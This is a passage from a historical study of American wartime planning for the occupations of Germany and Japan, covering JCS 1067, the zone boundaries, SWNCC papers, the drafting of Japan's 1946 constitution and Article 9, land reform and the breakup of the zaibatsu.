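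JCS 1067, the directive to the American commander, took its name from its number among the papers of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Governmental Affairs Institute's *Study of Policy Guidance Provided for US Military Government in Germany, WWII*, a once-secret history written for the Army in 1954, traces the directive to a draft of 1 September 1944, before Morgenthau's plan took hold. This complicates the many accounts that treat the directive as a military version of the Morgenthau Plan. A second version of the directive followed on 24 September. The British objected to it, and the two governments eventually gave up trying to issue it jointly. State, War and Treasury officials argued over revisions into the following spring, and Roosevelt initialled a summary of the policy on 23 March 1945.

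The U.S. State Department's *Directive to the Commander-in-Chief of the United States Forces of Occupation* (1945), the final text of the plan, is dated 10 May 1945, two days after the surrender. The Army had had an earlier version, JCS 1067, to plan with since the previous September. The directive formally rescinded JCS 1067, though officials kept using the number. ibiblio's *Directive to Commander in Chief of United States Forces of Occupation* (1945) shows that the government did not release the text to the public until 17 October, with a preface in which it advised readers to read the directive together with the agreement the Allies had since reached at Potsdam.

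The commander had to discourage fraternisation, meaning friendly relations between his troops and Germans. To denazify the country, he had to remove every Nazi Party member who had been more than a nominal participant from public office and from important posts in private business, and to arrest whole categories of officials. The directive did not allow him to keep such members in their jobs on the grounds that they were useful or hard to replace.

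Paragraph 16 of the directive forbade the U.S. commander to take steps "looking toward the economic rehabilitation of Germany" or designed to strengthen its economy, except as his other objectives required. Paragraph 32 told him to seek a ban on the production of steel, chemicals, machine tools, vehicles and other goods until the Allies settled which industries Germany could keep. *Directive to the Commander in Chief of the U.S. Occupation Forces* (1945), as excerpted by German History in Documents and Images, also barred him from doing anything that would tend to raise basic living conditions above those in any neighbouring Allied country.

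The exception came in paragraph 5. The commander could impose the economic controls needed to protect his forces and to maintain the supplies needed to prevent starvation, or "such disease and unrest as would endanger these forces". This seemingly narrow permission for emergency relief could justify reviving a good part of the economy. Someone had to decide how hungry people could get before they became dangerous, and the commander was best placed to do so. Preventing starvation also takes more than food. Farmers need fertiliser and tools, bread has to reach the cities by rail, and railways need coal, which miners can dig only if they have eaten.

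The denazification order contained no such chain. It ruled out in advance the most likely excuse, that a particular official was indispensable. This difference in drafting strongly affected how much each provision constrained the men who had to apply it.

### The directive in use

The Americans had expected to take over a working German administration. But according to HistoryNet, local and state government collapsed as the Allies advanced, and the Americans had to drop many of the specifics in their occupation manual. The American zone also held three million hungry forced labourers and millions of prisoners of war, who overwhelmed the relief plans.

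Population estimates failed for another reason. Officials had not foreseen that Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and the Soviet Union would expel nearly all the Germans from territories under their control. Yet planners had considered the possibility of mass transfers. In August 1944 the U.S. State Department had tentatively recommended opposing them immediately after the war, and it had a committee studying the question. The department's preference against transfers was a poor basis for estimating how many people Germany would have to feed.

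Lieutenant General Lucius Clay ran the military government as Eisenhower's deputy. He recalled in his memoirs that the directive shocked him and his financial adviser, Lewis Douglas, more because its drafters had failed to grasp Germany's economic conditions than because it was punitive. Douglas went to Washington to seek changes, got few, and resigned.

In July 1945 the Allied leaders met at Potsdam, and Clay submitted a proposed order for all four zone commanders, which Eisenhower had asked him to write, in *Memorandum for the Secretary of State*. The Potsdam agreement gave Clay another text to work with. It called for treating Germany as a single economic unit and allowed controls for constructive as well as restrictive purposes, but it was ambiguous enough for Clay's staff and Washington to read it differently.

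Pressure to revise the directive came from several sources that autumn, according to the Governmental Affairs Institute. In October the industry division of Clay's headquarters argued that Germany's direct capacity to make war was already gone, that a few specific controls would deal with the rest, and that the neighbouring countries needed Germany to recover quickly. Another group, under the economist Calvin Hoover, calculated that a standard of living like Germany's in 1932 would meet the Potsdam terms, but doubted that Germany could both reach even this standard and pay for the occupation under severe industrial disarmament. Clay warned Washington that Hoover "abhors destruction" and did not speak for him.

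The War Department sent a list of questions about the conflict to the State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee, which settled policy among the three departments. The War Department pointed out that the directives allowed help for food and coal production but did not take into account that both depended on the rest of the economy. Another order required Germany to export more coal than it could produce.

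Byron Price, whom President Truman had sent to look into relations between the Army and the Germans, reported in November that JCS 1067 had been written without any knowledge of actual conditions in the occupation, and that its detailed provisions were hard to apply in the field. The directive ran to 72 pages by his count, including appendices, and he thought a few hundred words of general principles would do instead. He also wanted more discretion in denazifying essential services and a rise in the official food ration from 1,550 to 2,000 calories a day.

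Hilldring asked Clay for his opinion, and Clay defended JCS 1067, which neither Price's report nor Clay's memoirs would lead a reader to expect. He said he did not understand what Price had in mind. He said that the directive, as modified by Potsdam, had "proved workable", that much of it was already law through the Allied Control Council (the joint body of the four occupying commanders), and that he did not know how he could have set up military government without it. A few days later he asked for twenty amendments, some of them drastic. He wanted to delete the ban on economic rehabilitation and the paragraph on fraternisation, judge individual Nazis in review tribunals instead of by fixed definitions, and limit automatic arrests. But he opposed writing official interpretations into the directive because he thought this would destroy its flexibility.

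These views conflict less than they seem to. By December 1945 Clay had laws, staff and agreements that depended on JCS 1067, so a complete rewrite would have caused some disruption even if the new text was better. He had also learned how to use the gaps in the existing directive.

The State Department gave him part of what he wanted by reinterpreting the existing rules. In a paper cabled to him on 7 December, the department held that the limits on German industry were not permanent and that the occupiers might import more than the disease and unrest formula required, to restart export industries and so reduce their own expenses. But it still gave coal exports to liberated countries priority over German industry, and it expected the removal of factories as reparations to go ahead.

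The ban on rehabilitation therefore formally remained in force for another nineteen months. In September 1946 James Byrnes, by then secretary of state, announced a friendlier policy in a speech at Stuttgart, but the Joint Chiefs did not replace JCS 1067 until 11 July 1947, after the foreign ministers had failed to agree on Germany at Moscow that spring. The new directive, JCS 1779, told Clay to help the Germans build a self-supporting state integrated into the European economy, with a rising standard of living. It contained no detailed statement on denazification, although JCS 1067 had gone into great detail about Nazis. *America Has New Plan for Germany's Recovery*, a press report from Berlin of 15 July in Papers Past, highlighted the instruction to oppose attempts to impose any outside form of government on Germany.

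### What became of the provisions

| Provision | Fate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Powers and basic rules for military government | Used | Clay built his administration on them, and much of JCS 1067 became Control Council law |
| Relief to prevent starvation, disease and unrest | Used, more widely than the wording suggests | It justified food imports, and officials later stretched the policy to cover some industrial revival |
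| No fraternisation | Overtaken | Soldiers ignored it, and commanders relaxed it in stages during 1945 |
| Central German agencies under Allied control | Overtaken | France refused to allow them |
| Bans on steel, chemicals and other production | Overtaken | They lasted only until Allied agreement, and the Allies set new limits in March 1946 |
| Removal of all but nominal Nazis | Binding | Officers had to dismiss people they needed, until German tribunals took over in 1946 |
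| No economic rehabilitation | Binding in part | Officials reinterpreted it from late 1945 but could not remove it until 1947 |
| Occupation zones | Binding | They became the basis of two German states |

Provisions that depended on forecasts of how Germans, Frenchmen or American soldiers would behave did badly compared with those that gave somebody authority. The disease and unrest formula outlasted the rest of the economic wording. In December 1947, five months after JCS 1067 ended, British and American negotiators were still dividing responsibility for imports under the formula, which they classed as "Category A" supplies for accounting.

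Dismantling also continued after the policy behind it had changed. According to the U.S. State Department, a revised, more generous plan for industry in the American and British zones was released on 29 August 1947. Congress then attacked the removal of factories as a waste of American aid, while the State and Army Departments defended it, and the dispute lasted until agreements in April 1949. The United States had promised reparations to other countries, so officials could not simply drop reparations when they changed their minds about German recovery.

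### The zone boundaries

A British committee had worked out the basic zones before the European Advisory Commission met. Britain proposed them in January 1944, and the Soviet delegation accepted the line around its own zone the next month. The Americans took longer because Roosevelt resisted taking the south. In November 1943 he had pencilled a different division on a map, with an American zone in the northwest. According to an official history on ibiblio, Army planners prepared to occupy either zone while he held out.

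The commission signed its protocol on 12 September 1944 without settling who would take which western zone. Roosevelt accepted the southern zone at Quebec a few days later. In their history of the Quebec conference, the Joint Chiefs of Staff call the talks on the zones perhaps its most far-reaching exchange, although the Morgenthau Plan attracted much more attention at the time. On 1 February 1945, in a telegram quoted in *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)*, the American and British foreign ministers told their representatives in London that both governments approved the protocol.

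When the fighting stopped, American troops held a large part of the future Soviet zone. Churchill wanted them to stay as a bargaining chip. Truman refused, and in July they withdrew to a line that diplomats had drawn before anyone knew where the armies would meet. The agreement that set this line also entitled the Western powers to sectors of Berlin, which Soviet troops had captured, so Truman had a practical reason to keep it. That summer, an official who had just joined Clay's staff wrote home that he disliked the zones and took no responsibility for them. He also disapproved of some of the directives, but thought Potsdam would straighten many of them out.

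In his letter, he anticipated the difference between the two kinds of plan. The American government could change its own directive, though even that took two years, but changing the zones required the consent of the other occupying powers. The agreement on control machinery made matters worse by giving each commander supreme authority in his own zone while requiring all of them to agree on questions affecting Germany as a whole. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State to President Roosevelt* (November 1944) had called for running the German economy as nearly as possible as a unit, and the Potsdam conference endorsed the idea. But France, which had received a zone without attending the conference, blocked the central agencies that a single economy needed. Price, Clay and the War Department all wanted the agencies but could not overcome the French veto.

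The American and British zones were hard to merge even though both governments had agreed to do it. The Americans had given most powers in their zone to the Länder, the German states, while the British had given them to central ministries for the whole zone. When the two governments agreed in December 1946 to merge the zones economically, the new joint agencies inherited the British system and nearly all its staff. The Governmental Affairs Institute found that in June 1947 the joint economics administration was still directly handling many transactions for the British zone that state ministries decided in the American one. The American-zone states, which answered to elected parliaments, resisted its orders. A reorganisation in June 1947 worked poorly, and by December the military governors were preparing another.

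This is much clearer evidence of lock-in than the age of the boundary alone. It does not show that the commission caused Germany's division, because the conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union might well have hardened some line wherever their armies stood. The plan determined where the line ran and gave each occupier nearly complete power on its own side, and the inner German border then lasted until 1990. A review clause would probably have helped very little, since the powers that had to agree on a revision were in conflict with each other.

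### Whether JCS 1067 delayed recovery

Historians disagree about how much the directive mattered. Clay's memoirs and Price's report support the older view that it held Germany back for two years. Some documents also support this view. In September 1945 the Joint Chiefs told Eisenhower's headquarters that Washington was still considering reparations and exports, and the Governmental Affairs Institute says such decisions were postponed because of uncertainty over whether the directive could accommodate what Germany needed. Money was another constraint. Congress funded imports to prevent disease and unrest, and did not extend that appropriation to recovery until 1948.

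John Gimbel, in *The American Occupation of Germany* (1968), rejected the view that a harsh policy gave way to a constructive one in 1947. He thought American officials had pursued several aims from the beginning, including economic recovery, and he put much of the blame for the failure to unite the economy on France. Clay's cables of December 1945 and the State Department's reinterpretation the same week fit this view well. Both sides can draw on Paul Hammond's 1963 study of how Washington wrote the directive. In Hammond's account, the directive was a product of bargaining between departments, and the War Department had wanted short-term instructions that would limit its commander's responsibilities. If so, part of the trouble was that a text for the first chaotic months stayed in force for two years.

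Britain never adopted JCS 1067, but its zone had shortages too. By 1947 the merged British and American zones were in a food crisis, and Britain was asking the United States to take over most of the cost. The comparison is rough, because the British zone contained the bombed cities of the Ruhr and Britain was short of dollars. Shortages also continued after JCS 1779 replaced JCS 1067 in July 1947. The new directive removed the ban on rehabilitation, but Clay still had to seek currency reform through all four powers. Goods returned to the shops in quantity only after the Western powers introduced a new currency on their own in June 1948.

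On this evidence, JCS 1067 probably caused some delay, mostly by making officials wait for permission and by limiting aid to relief. Shortages of coal and transport, the worthless currency and the division into zones look like larger causes. Nobody can say precisely how much delay each caused, because they all operated at once.

### What the people and the facts contributed

Ziemke suggests that the Army's doctrine and training before 1943 were in some ways more significant than its later plans for Germany. Detachments had to replace mayors, find food and reopen schools regardless of what Washington decided about steel. An officer who knew what a town government does could start on this work even if the planners had wrongly assumed that the town would still have one.

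The evidence for particular contributions is weaker than the claim suggests. The best documented case is the corps plan of 1942, because its author is known to have used the manual and the Rhineland report. The school had a thousand graduates, but that number does not measure how well they governed. A fair test would compare towns under trained officers with similar towns under untrained ones, but the Army did not assign officers with such a test in mind. Clay, who got the top job, did not come from the school. He was an engineer who had spent most of the war managing procurement.

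By July 1944 researchers had also written War Department guides to German elementary schools, universities, churches and youth, among other subjects. A change of policy need not make such a guide out of date, because a lenient occupation and a harsh one can both use a list of who trains the teachers. Economic facts went out of date faster. Hoover's group could calculate a pre-war standard of living from old statistics, but to apply it they had to assume a population of 70 million and leave out the damage that dividing the economy into zones would do. The officials who drafted JCS 1779 later had to correct earlier assumptions about Germany's borders, population and exports.

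Expertise also left the country as the soldiers who had fought the war went home. By the end of June 1946, the field detachments were much smaller, partly civilian, and limited to observing and advising German authorities. Price had wanted the time before the handover to civilians spent recruiting the best people available. The Army had been training officers for military government for four years, but too few of them were willing to stay.

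## Case record: the plans for occupied Japan

Until August 1945, officials in Washington planned to suspend the emperor's powers and take over Japan's national government. Japan then surrendered before any invasion, with its ministries and police still working, and the officials rewrote their main policy paper in about three weeks. The Americans had made the opposite mistake in Germany, where they expected to find a working administration and found none.

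### The planners and their president

Few people in the State Department knew Japan well when the war began, so the department relied on two private organisations. The War and Peace Studies project of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York association of foreign policy experts, did much of the early work. The Institute of Pacific Relations held conferences for scholars and officials from countries around the Pacific. In *Architects of Occupation* (2017), a history of the planning, Dayna Barnes argues that the department effectively "outsourced its long-range planning activities" to such groups. Barnhart, Johnstone and colleagues (2018), in *Roundtable Review*, mostly praise the book, but Johnstone wanted more evidence of how much the think tanks influenced official plans, since officials could have heard ideas at shared conferences without adopting them.

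The department's own work on Japan began in August 1942, when George Blakeslee, a professor at Clark University, took charge of a small Far Eastern unit. Hugh Borton, a historian of Japan, worked with him, and Eugene Dooman and Joseph Ballantine, diplomats who had served in Japan for years, also became leading planners. The National Diet Library's *Military Defeat and Efforts to Reform the Constitution* traces their papers. In March 1944 Blakeslee answered questions from the War and Navy Departments with a statement of American aims. A senior State Department committee thought it too lenient, and he revised it by May. The statement divided Japan's future into a strict occupation, a period of close supervision, and a return to the international community. The U.S. State Department's *Postwar policy planning in regard to Japan and areas under Japanese control* lists nineteen memoranda from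 1944 by the department's committee on the Far East alone.

The planners disagreed about how harsh the peace should be. Dooman, Ballantine and other Japan specialists thought that economic need and a flawed settlement after the First World War had helped to drive Japanese expansion. They believed a poor and isolated Japan would be dangerous, and wanted to tie it to world trade. The department's China specialists favoured a harsher peace, and the most powerful of them, Stanley Hornbeck, thought Japan beyond redemption. But a mild trade policy was compatible with drastic changes inside the country. Herbert Norman, a Canadian diplomat and historian, blamed militarism on feudal inequalities, which pointed towards land reform and the break-up of the great family-controlled combines, the zaibatsu. Borton had written in 1940 that the structure of Japan's government gave the armed forces too much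 power.

Roosevelt did little to settle the argument. Barnes (2017) recounts in *Roosevelt and the Postwar World* that he told the State Department in 1942 he wanted a basket of plans to pick from at the end of the war. He seldom told the planners what he was thinking. In 1940 Joseph Grew, the ambassador in Tokyo, had asked for guidance and received a reply about "five continents and seven seas". Barnes infers from scattered remarks that the president wanted a hard peace. He wanted Japan to have no aircraft larger than an elastic-powered toy, and for the few weeks in 1944 when he supported the Morgenthau Plan for Germany, he thought it should apply to Japan too. The department's specialists had already worked out that Japan could not feed itself from its own farmland, but he had not consulted them. At Cairo in 1943 he offered China the leading role in the occupation, but Chiang Kai-shek declined.

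Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state during the war, later called the department's planning "theoretical and unreal". Rob Snow, an Army strategist, argues in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Architects of Occupation* that vague direction is normal, and that competent planners make reasonable assumptions and prepare a range of options. That is a fair defence of how they worked, but there was a limit to what they could assume. Snow also notes that Roosevelt had offered the Kuril Islands to Stalin and the Ryukyus to Chiang without telling the officials who were planning Japan's future.

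After Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, the planners had a president who was more likely to sign their policy paper on Japan. Truman knew little about Roosevelt's intentions, and he relied on Stimson and on Grew, who by then was often running the State Department. The planners had also joined officials from the War and Navy Departments on the State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee (SWNCC). Roosevelt would have received a paper too had he lived, because the War Department had already asked for a short policy statement on 6 April. The State Department's first summary is dated 12 April.

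The planners did not get everything they wanted from Truman's administration. John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, edited the main papers to limit American responsibility for reviving Japan's economy. Barnes describes the final wartime plans as tougher than the earlier ones.

### From direct to indirect rule

The first full draft was the State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee's *Politico-Military Problems in the Far East* (1945), dated 11 June and known as SWNCC 150. The table compares it with the committee's *United States Initial Post-Defeat Policy Relating to Japan* (1945), which came two days after Japan first offered to surrender, and with SWNCC 150/4, which Truman approved on 6 September.

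| Subject | SWNCC 150, 11 June | SWNCC 150/2, 12 August | SWNCC 150/4, 6 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor | Loses his constitutional powers at once | Keeps his position under the Supreme Commander's authority | The same, but the commander need not support him |
| National policy | Military government takes it over | The commander works through the emperor or a Japanese administration | Japanese ministries run domestic affairs on his instructions |
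| Political parties | Dissolve those that exist | Encourage democratic ones | Encourage democratic ones |
| Living standards | Take no steps to raise them out of line with neighbouring peoples' | Prepare for the economy to meet peacetime needs | Let the Japanese repair their own economy for peaceful needs |
| Industrial combines | Favour wider ownership | Favour wider ownership | Favour a programme to dissolve them |
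| Stages | Three periods, from strict occupation to normal relations | None | None |

The June draft borrowed from the policy for Germany. The War Department had asked for a statement like the one on Germany that Roosevelt approved in March, and the draft's limit on living standards and its wording about preventing starvation, disease and unrest resemble passages in JCS 1067. That limit was gone from the August draft. In Germany, a similar restriction lasted two years because it had already become an order.

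The National Diet Library's *U.S. Initial Post-Surrender Policy for Japan* attributes the move to indirect rule to the Potsdam Declaration of late July, which set out the Allies' terms for Japan's surrender. The State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee added the idea on 11 August. The War Department then took the lead, because Japan had surrendered sooner than expected, and made the wording more definite. The committee's SWNCC 150/4 gave two reasons for indirect rule, the character of Japanese society and the wish to use as few American troops and resources as possible. It also said that the policy was "to use the existing form of Government in Japan, not to support it". The commander could still replace officials or act directly if they did not do what he required. If the Japanese used force to change their government, he was to intervene only to protect his troops and the aims of the occupation.

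Even in June, when the planners intended direct rule, they meant to keep Japanese officials and make them carry out the military government's orders. The August change therefore mattered most at the top of government, where a Japanese cabinet would now decide how to apply American policy and could delay or bargain.

The old plan nearly took effect anyway. When Japan signed the surrender on 2 September, Washington had already sent the new policy to General Douglas MacArthur, the Supreme Commander, but his staff had proclamations ready that would have imposed military government, with American military courts and occupation currency. The next day, Japan's foreign minister, Shigemitsu Mamoru, persuaded MacArthur to withdraw them. Officers who had trained to govern Japanese towns mostly observed Japanese officials governing them during the occupation. Barnes also notes that much of the military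 planning dealt with problems that never arose, including a mass insurgency.

Indirect rule was a hurried decision, but it had lasting effects. MacArthur's headquarters abolished the Home Ministry, which had controlled the police and local government, but it needed the economic ministries to distribute food and materials. Those ministries came out of the occupation stronger than almost any other part of the old state.

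### Keeping the emperor

The wartime planners never decided what to do about the emperor. Grew tried and failed to have the Potsdam Declaration promise that Japan could keep the throne, which he thought would bring an earlier surrender. Barnes says in her reply to the reviewers that she gave the question little space because the planners had left it unresolved.

The State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee finally dealt with the imperial institution in *Reform of the Japanese Governmental System* (1946), known as SWNCC 228. Under the paper, approved on 7 January, MacArthur was to encourage the Japanese either to abolish the institution or to make it more democratic. If they kept it, the paper called for six safeguards. Among other things, the emperor would act on important matters only on the cabinet's advice, would lose all military authority, and would depend on parliament for his household's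 expenses.

On 25 January MacArthur cabled Eisenhower, by then Army chief of staff, to argue against trying the emperor as a war criminal, and warned that a trial might require a million troops. Nobody could test that figure, and MacArthur had good reason to choose a high one. On 1 February Brigadier General Courtney Whitney, the head of MacArthur's Government Section, reminded him in a *Memorandum for the Supreme Commander* that he had to consult the Joint Chiefs of Staff before removing the emperor, which he did not have to do if he left the emperor in place.

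MacArthur himself decided to keep the emperor. The constitution of 1946 made the emperor a symbol of the state, required the cabinet's advice and approval for his official acts, and left his household's budget to parliament. A plan that assumed abolition would have been useless here, but SWNCC 228 still fitted because it had separate provisions for keeping the throne and for abolishing it.

### The constitution

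Some of SWNCC 228 addressed specific weaknesses in Japan's system of government under the constitution of 1889. If parliament rejected the budget, the previous year's budget took effect automatically, so a prime minister who lost parliament's confidence still had money. An ordinance of 1898 required the ministers of war and the navy to be serving senior officers, and the services could bring down a cabinet by ordering their minister to resign. SWNCC 228 called for parliamentary control of the budget, civilian ministers, and a cabinet that must resign or call an election if it lost parliament's confidence. It deliberately left some matters, such as the details of election law, to a representative Japanese government, which was expected to handle them better.

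This was the most detailed plan for Japan's political system, and the planners wrote it after the surrender. The National Diet Library dates an earlier version to 8 October 1945. It was still an advance plan, because it set the terms for a new constitution that nobody had yet begun to write.

MacArthur was not strictly bound by SWNCC 228 when it reached Tokyo. The Allies had agreed to create a Far Eastern Commission of eleven countries to set occupation policy, so the United States could no longer issue directives on the constitution on its own. The National Diet Library's *Reform of the Japanese Governmental System* (2003) explains that Washington therefore sent him the paper on 11 January for his "information".

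The Commission was due to start work on 26 February. In the memorandum of 1 February, Whitney argued that MacArthur could act on the constitution until the Commission made a decision. After that, Whitney wrote, any member of the Allied Council, a four-power body in Tokyo, could object to a constitutional order, and MacArthur's decision would no longer be final. The same day, the newspaper *Mainichi Shimbun* published a conservative draft by a Japanese government committee. MacArthur rejected the committee's approach and ordered his own staff to write a constitution.

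The National Diet Library's *GHQ Original Draft* describes how Whitney's staff drafted the constitution. Whitney gathered them on 4 February and told them to work in absolute secrecy. Eight committees each took a subject, such as the legislature or the executive, and a steering committee assembled their work into 92 articles. They finished on 12 February. The next day Whitney gave the draft to Japanese ministers, who had expected to discuss their own, and on 22 February the cabinet in effect accepted it. This policy window lasted less than four weeks, and SWNCC 228 had arrived just before it opened.

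The staff used the paper as a "control document", checking their draft against it. Many of the paper's provisions, including those on the budget and votes of no confidence, have close counterparts in the final constitution. A memorandum held by Charles Kades, Whitney's deputy on the steering committee, is weaker evidence of the paper's use. It criticised the Japanese draft using ten principles taken from SWNCC 228 and the Potsdam Declaration, but the National Diet Library's *Charles Kades' Comments on the "Gist of the Revision of the Constitution"* dates it to 12 February, when the American draft was already complete. By then it could only justify the decision to replace the Japanese text.

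SWNCC 228 allowed the Japanese government to be ordered to make reforms only as a last resort, because people would be less likely to support reforms they knew foreigners had imposed. MacArthur's staff ignored this advice. Whitney's staff wrote the whole constitution in nine days and told ministers that the emperor's position might be at risk if they didn't accept it. For decades afterwards, Japanese conservatives complained that foreigners had written the constitution, as the planners had feared. But the planners were wrong about public support, which proved strong enough to prevent any amendment.

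Other parts of the draft had no source in the plan. SWNCC 228 did not mention women specifically, but Beate Sirota, a 22-year-old staff member who had grown up in Tokyo, collected foreign constitutions from the city's libraries and wrote clauses on equality in marriage. The staff also proposed a single-chamber parliament, although SWNCC 228 had allowed a second chamber if it could only delay legislation. According to Country Studies, the Japanese insisted on two elected chambers. The planners had wanted civil rights protected for everyone under Japanese jurisdiction, but Japanese officials removed a clause on foreigners, and the guarantees in the final Japanese text refer to nationals.

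### Article 9

Article 9, the constitution's best-known provision, renounces war. It came from one of MacArthur's three instructions to his drafters, which the National Diet Library reproduces as *Three basic points stated by Supreme Commander to be "musts"*. In his version, Japan gave up war "even for preserving its own security". The planners had wanted Japan disarmed but had not sought a constitutional ban. SWNCC 228 dealt with the armed forces only by putting them under civilian control.

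Historians still argue about who thought of the ban. MacArthur later credited the prime minister, Shidehara Kijūrō. *Who Is the Author of Article 9 of the Constitution of Japan?*, an article on the Japanese website Nippon.com, discusses a letter that reached MacArthur's headquarters by 20 January 1946, although nobody knows who delivered or read it. None of these possible origins involves the planners in Washington.

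Kades dropped the words about Japan's own security because he thought every country had a right to defend itself. A parliamentary committee then added a phrase that tied the ban on armed forces to "the aim of the preceding paragraph". Some members of the Far Eastern Commission feared that a later government might read the phrase as permission to rearm for defence, so they insisted that all ministers be civilians. This requirement had been in SWNCC 228, which Washington had also sent to its representative on the Commission. The American drafters had left it out, presumably because a country without an army would have no officers to appoint. The planners had called it advisable even though they expected the armed forces to disappear, and it became useful after Japan rearmed.

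### Land reform

SWNCC 150/4 favoured policies that would spread income and business ownership more widely, but this goal was vague, and the document did not mention land reform by name. Robert Fearey, one of the State Department's planners, had worked on farm tenancy with Wolf Ladejinsky, an expert at the Department of Agriculture, but their proposals had not become policy. Fearey went to Tokyo after the surrender and wrote a memorandum on the subject that reached MacArthur in October 1945. Ladejinsky joined MacArthur's staff that winter.

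Japanese officials had plans too. Reformers in the agriculture ministry had wanted to help tenant farmers for years, and they produced a land reform bill in the autumn of 1945, before MacArthur ordered one on 9 December. The Americans thought the first law let landlords keep too much land, and the British Commonwealth's representative on the Allied Council proposed stricter limits, which shaped a second law in October 1946. The government bought all the land of absentee owners, and in most of Japan it let resident landlords keep only about one hectare of rented land. It sold the rest to tenants. Inflation had made the fixed prices almost worthless, so the purchase came close to confiscation. By 1950 tenants worked about a tenth of Japan's farmland, down from nearly half.

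The wartime plan for Japan contributed little to the land reform beyond an aim so loose that it could have supported a much weaker measure. The process of planning helped more, because Fearey and Ladejinsky brought their research to people with the power to use it. But the Americans also relied on a ministry that indirect rule had kept in place and that knew who owned which field. Village land committees elected by tenants, owner-farmers and landlords then carried out the reform locally. An American military government with few Japanese speakers would have struggled to do the same.

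### The industrial combines

Each of Japan's largest combines, including Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda, had a family holding company that controlled banks, mines, factories and trading firms. At the start of September 1945, the planners had an instruction to favour dissolving the combines but no programme for doing so. The instruction was not in the policy paper on 12 August. It appeared in the following weeks, while the War Department and the Joint Chiefs were revising the paper.

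Yasuda, one of the conglomerates targeted for breakup, proposed the first detailed plan. It offered to dissolve its own holding company, and in November 1945 MacArthur accepted the plan as a model for the other three. The plan would remove the families from control but leave the operating companies largely intact. Washington then sent a mission of antitrust experts under the economist Corwin Edwards, who recommended going much further. His proposals became American policy and went to the Far Eastern Commission in 1947. Japan passed an antimonopoly law in April that year and a law to break up large companies in December.

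By then some Americans had turned against the programme. Opponents published Edwards's proposals, which the government had kept confidential, and Senator William Knowland attacked them in Congress as a threat to Japan's recovery. The detailed measures had taken so long to prepare that their aim, which had been in official policy for more than two years, had lost support.

### The change of course

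In January 1948 Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, said publicly that the original aims of the occupation conflicted with the need to make Japan self-supporting. George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, visited Tokyo in March and advised against further reform. In October Truman approved a new policy that put economic recovery first, and under it MacArthur was not to press for more reform laws. Cold War fears and the expense to American taxpayers both contributed to the change.

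The new policy is a useful test of lock-in because the government that had ordered the reforms now wanted to stop or reverse several of them.

| Measure | Fate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Break-up of large companies | Mostly abandoned | Officials designated 325 firms in February 1948 but split only 11 |
| Removal of factories as reparations | Reversed | The United States stopped the programme in May 1949 |
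| Purge of wartime leaders | Reversed | Most of the roughly 200,000 people it had barred could return to public life by 1952 |
| Strikes by public employees | Reversed | MacArthur had the government ban them in July 1948 |
| Locally controlled police | Reversed later | Japan's parliament recentralised the police in 1954 |
| Ban on armed forces | Weakened in practice | A police reserve created in 1950 became the Self-Defense Forces in 1954, but Article 9 stayed the same |
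| Ban on holding companies | Entrenched | It lasted until 1997 |
| Land reform | Entrenched | Former landlords received payments in 1965, but not their land |
| Constitution | Entrenched | Opponents never gathered enough votes to amend it |

MacArthur or the cabinet could change the purge and the strike rules with an order. The company break-ups were easy to stop because they had barely begun. Officials had mostly finished dissolving the family holding companies, and that change lasted. Companies from the old combines regrouped around their banks in the 1950s, but the families did not recover control.

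By 1948 the land reform had created several million new landowners. Conservative governments came to depend on their votes, so even politicians who disliked the occupation's other reforms left the land reform alone. It later hampered farming, because a 1952 law preserved the limits on how much land a farmer could own. By the 1960s, officials who wanted larger, more efficient farms had to work around those limits.

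Article 9 is the clearest case of lock-in, because it soon obstructed the United States, which had written it. In 1951 the American envoy John Foster Dulles pressed Japan to build a large army. Yoshida Shigeru, the prime minister, refused, citing the constitution, the economy and public opinion. Two years later Vice-President Richard Nixon said in Tokyo that the United States had made a mistake in disarming Japan in 1946. Yoshida found the article a convenient excuse for low military spending, so it was partly a Japanese preference that constrained the Americans. Still, Japan's conservatives wanted to revise the constitution from the 1950s onwards and could not. An amendment requires two-thirds of both chambers and a majority in a referendum, and the Wilson Quarterly noted fifty years after the drafting that Japan had never amended the constitution.

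The Americans' own policy papers barely constrained them. Truman replaced the 1945 policy three years later. The provisions that survived the change were those that had been written into Japanese law or adopted by Japanese voters or property owners.

### Did the wartime plans shape the occupation?

Barnes concludes that the broad wartime plans became the basis of later policy, although officials amended them in response to conditions in Japan. She also thinks one central idea, that trade would make Japan peaceful, stayed constant throughout the occupation. Johnstone objected that her book contains surprisingly little on what the plans proposed, which makes it hard to tell how they were put into practice, or to accept her view that they were useful despite their breadth. Jennifer Miller, another reviewer, thought that Barnes neglected the planners' discussions of democracy and of Japan's domestic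 problems, and gave too little attention to the War Department. Barnes largely conceded Johnstone's objection and said she should have printed the key documents, which are short.

In her doctoral thesis, *Armchair occupation* (2013), Barnes set out to explain where American policy came from. Her account ends in 1945, so it doesn't cover what happened to the policy afterwards. At the end of her reply to the reviewers, she leaves future researchers the question of how useful the long-range planning was during the occupation.

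The drafts support her on aims, since disarmament, wider ownership and eventual trade appear in the June, August and September versions. But broad aims don't easily become obsolete, so their survival is weak evidence that the plans had much effect. The division into three stages, the most plan-like part of Blakeslee's 1944 work, reached the June draft almost unchanged but was gone by 12 August, and direct rule was dropped at about the same time.

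The idea about trade is harder to judge. The Japan specialists certainly held it before the Cold War gave anyone another reason to hold it. But in SWNCC 150/4 the Allies refused to take on the burden of repairing Japan's economy, and the more detailed directive that the Joint Chiefs sent MacArthur in November 1945 set a similar policy. When Washington started paying for recovery in 1948, Kennan and the Army had their own reasons, and they could have reached that policy without reading anything from 1944.

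People connect the wartime plans to the occupation better than documents do. Grew and Dooman left the State Department within weeks of the surrender, and a China specialist replaced Ballantine as head of Far Eastern affairs, so the leading advocates of a mild peace were gone when the occupation began. Borton stayed and had a large part in writing SWNCC 228. Its analysis of military ministers repeats criticism of the armed forces' political power that he had published before Pearl Harbor, and the remedy is in Japan's constitution today. Fearey's work on land reform reached Tokyo in a similar way. In both cases, a planner carried an idea into a decision that the wartime plan had left open.

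## Comparing occupations: Iraq, Korea and the cross-country studies

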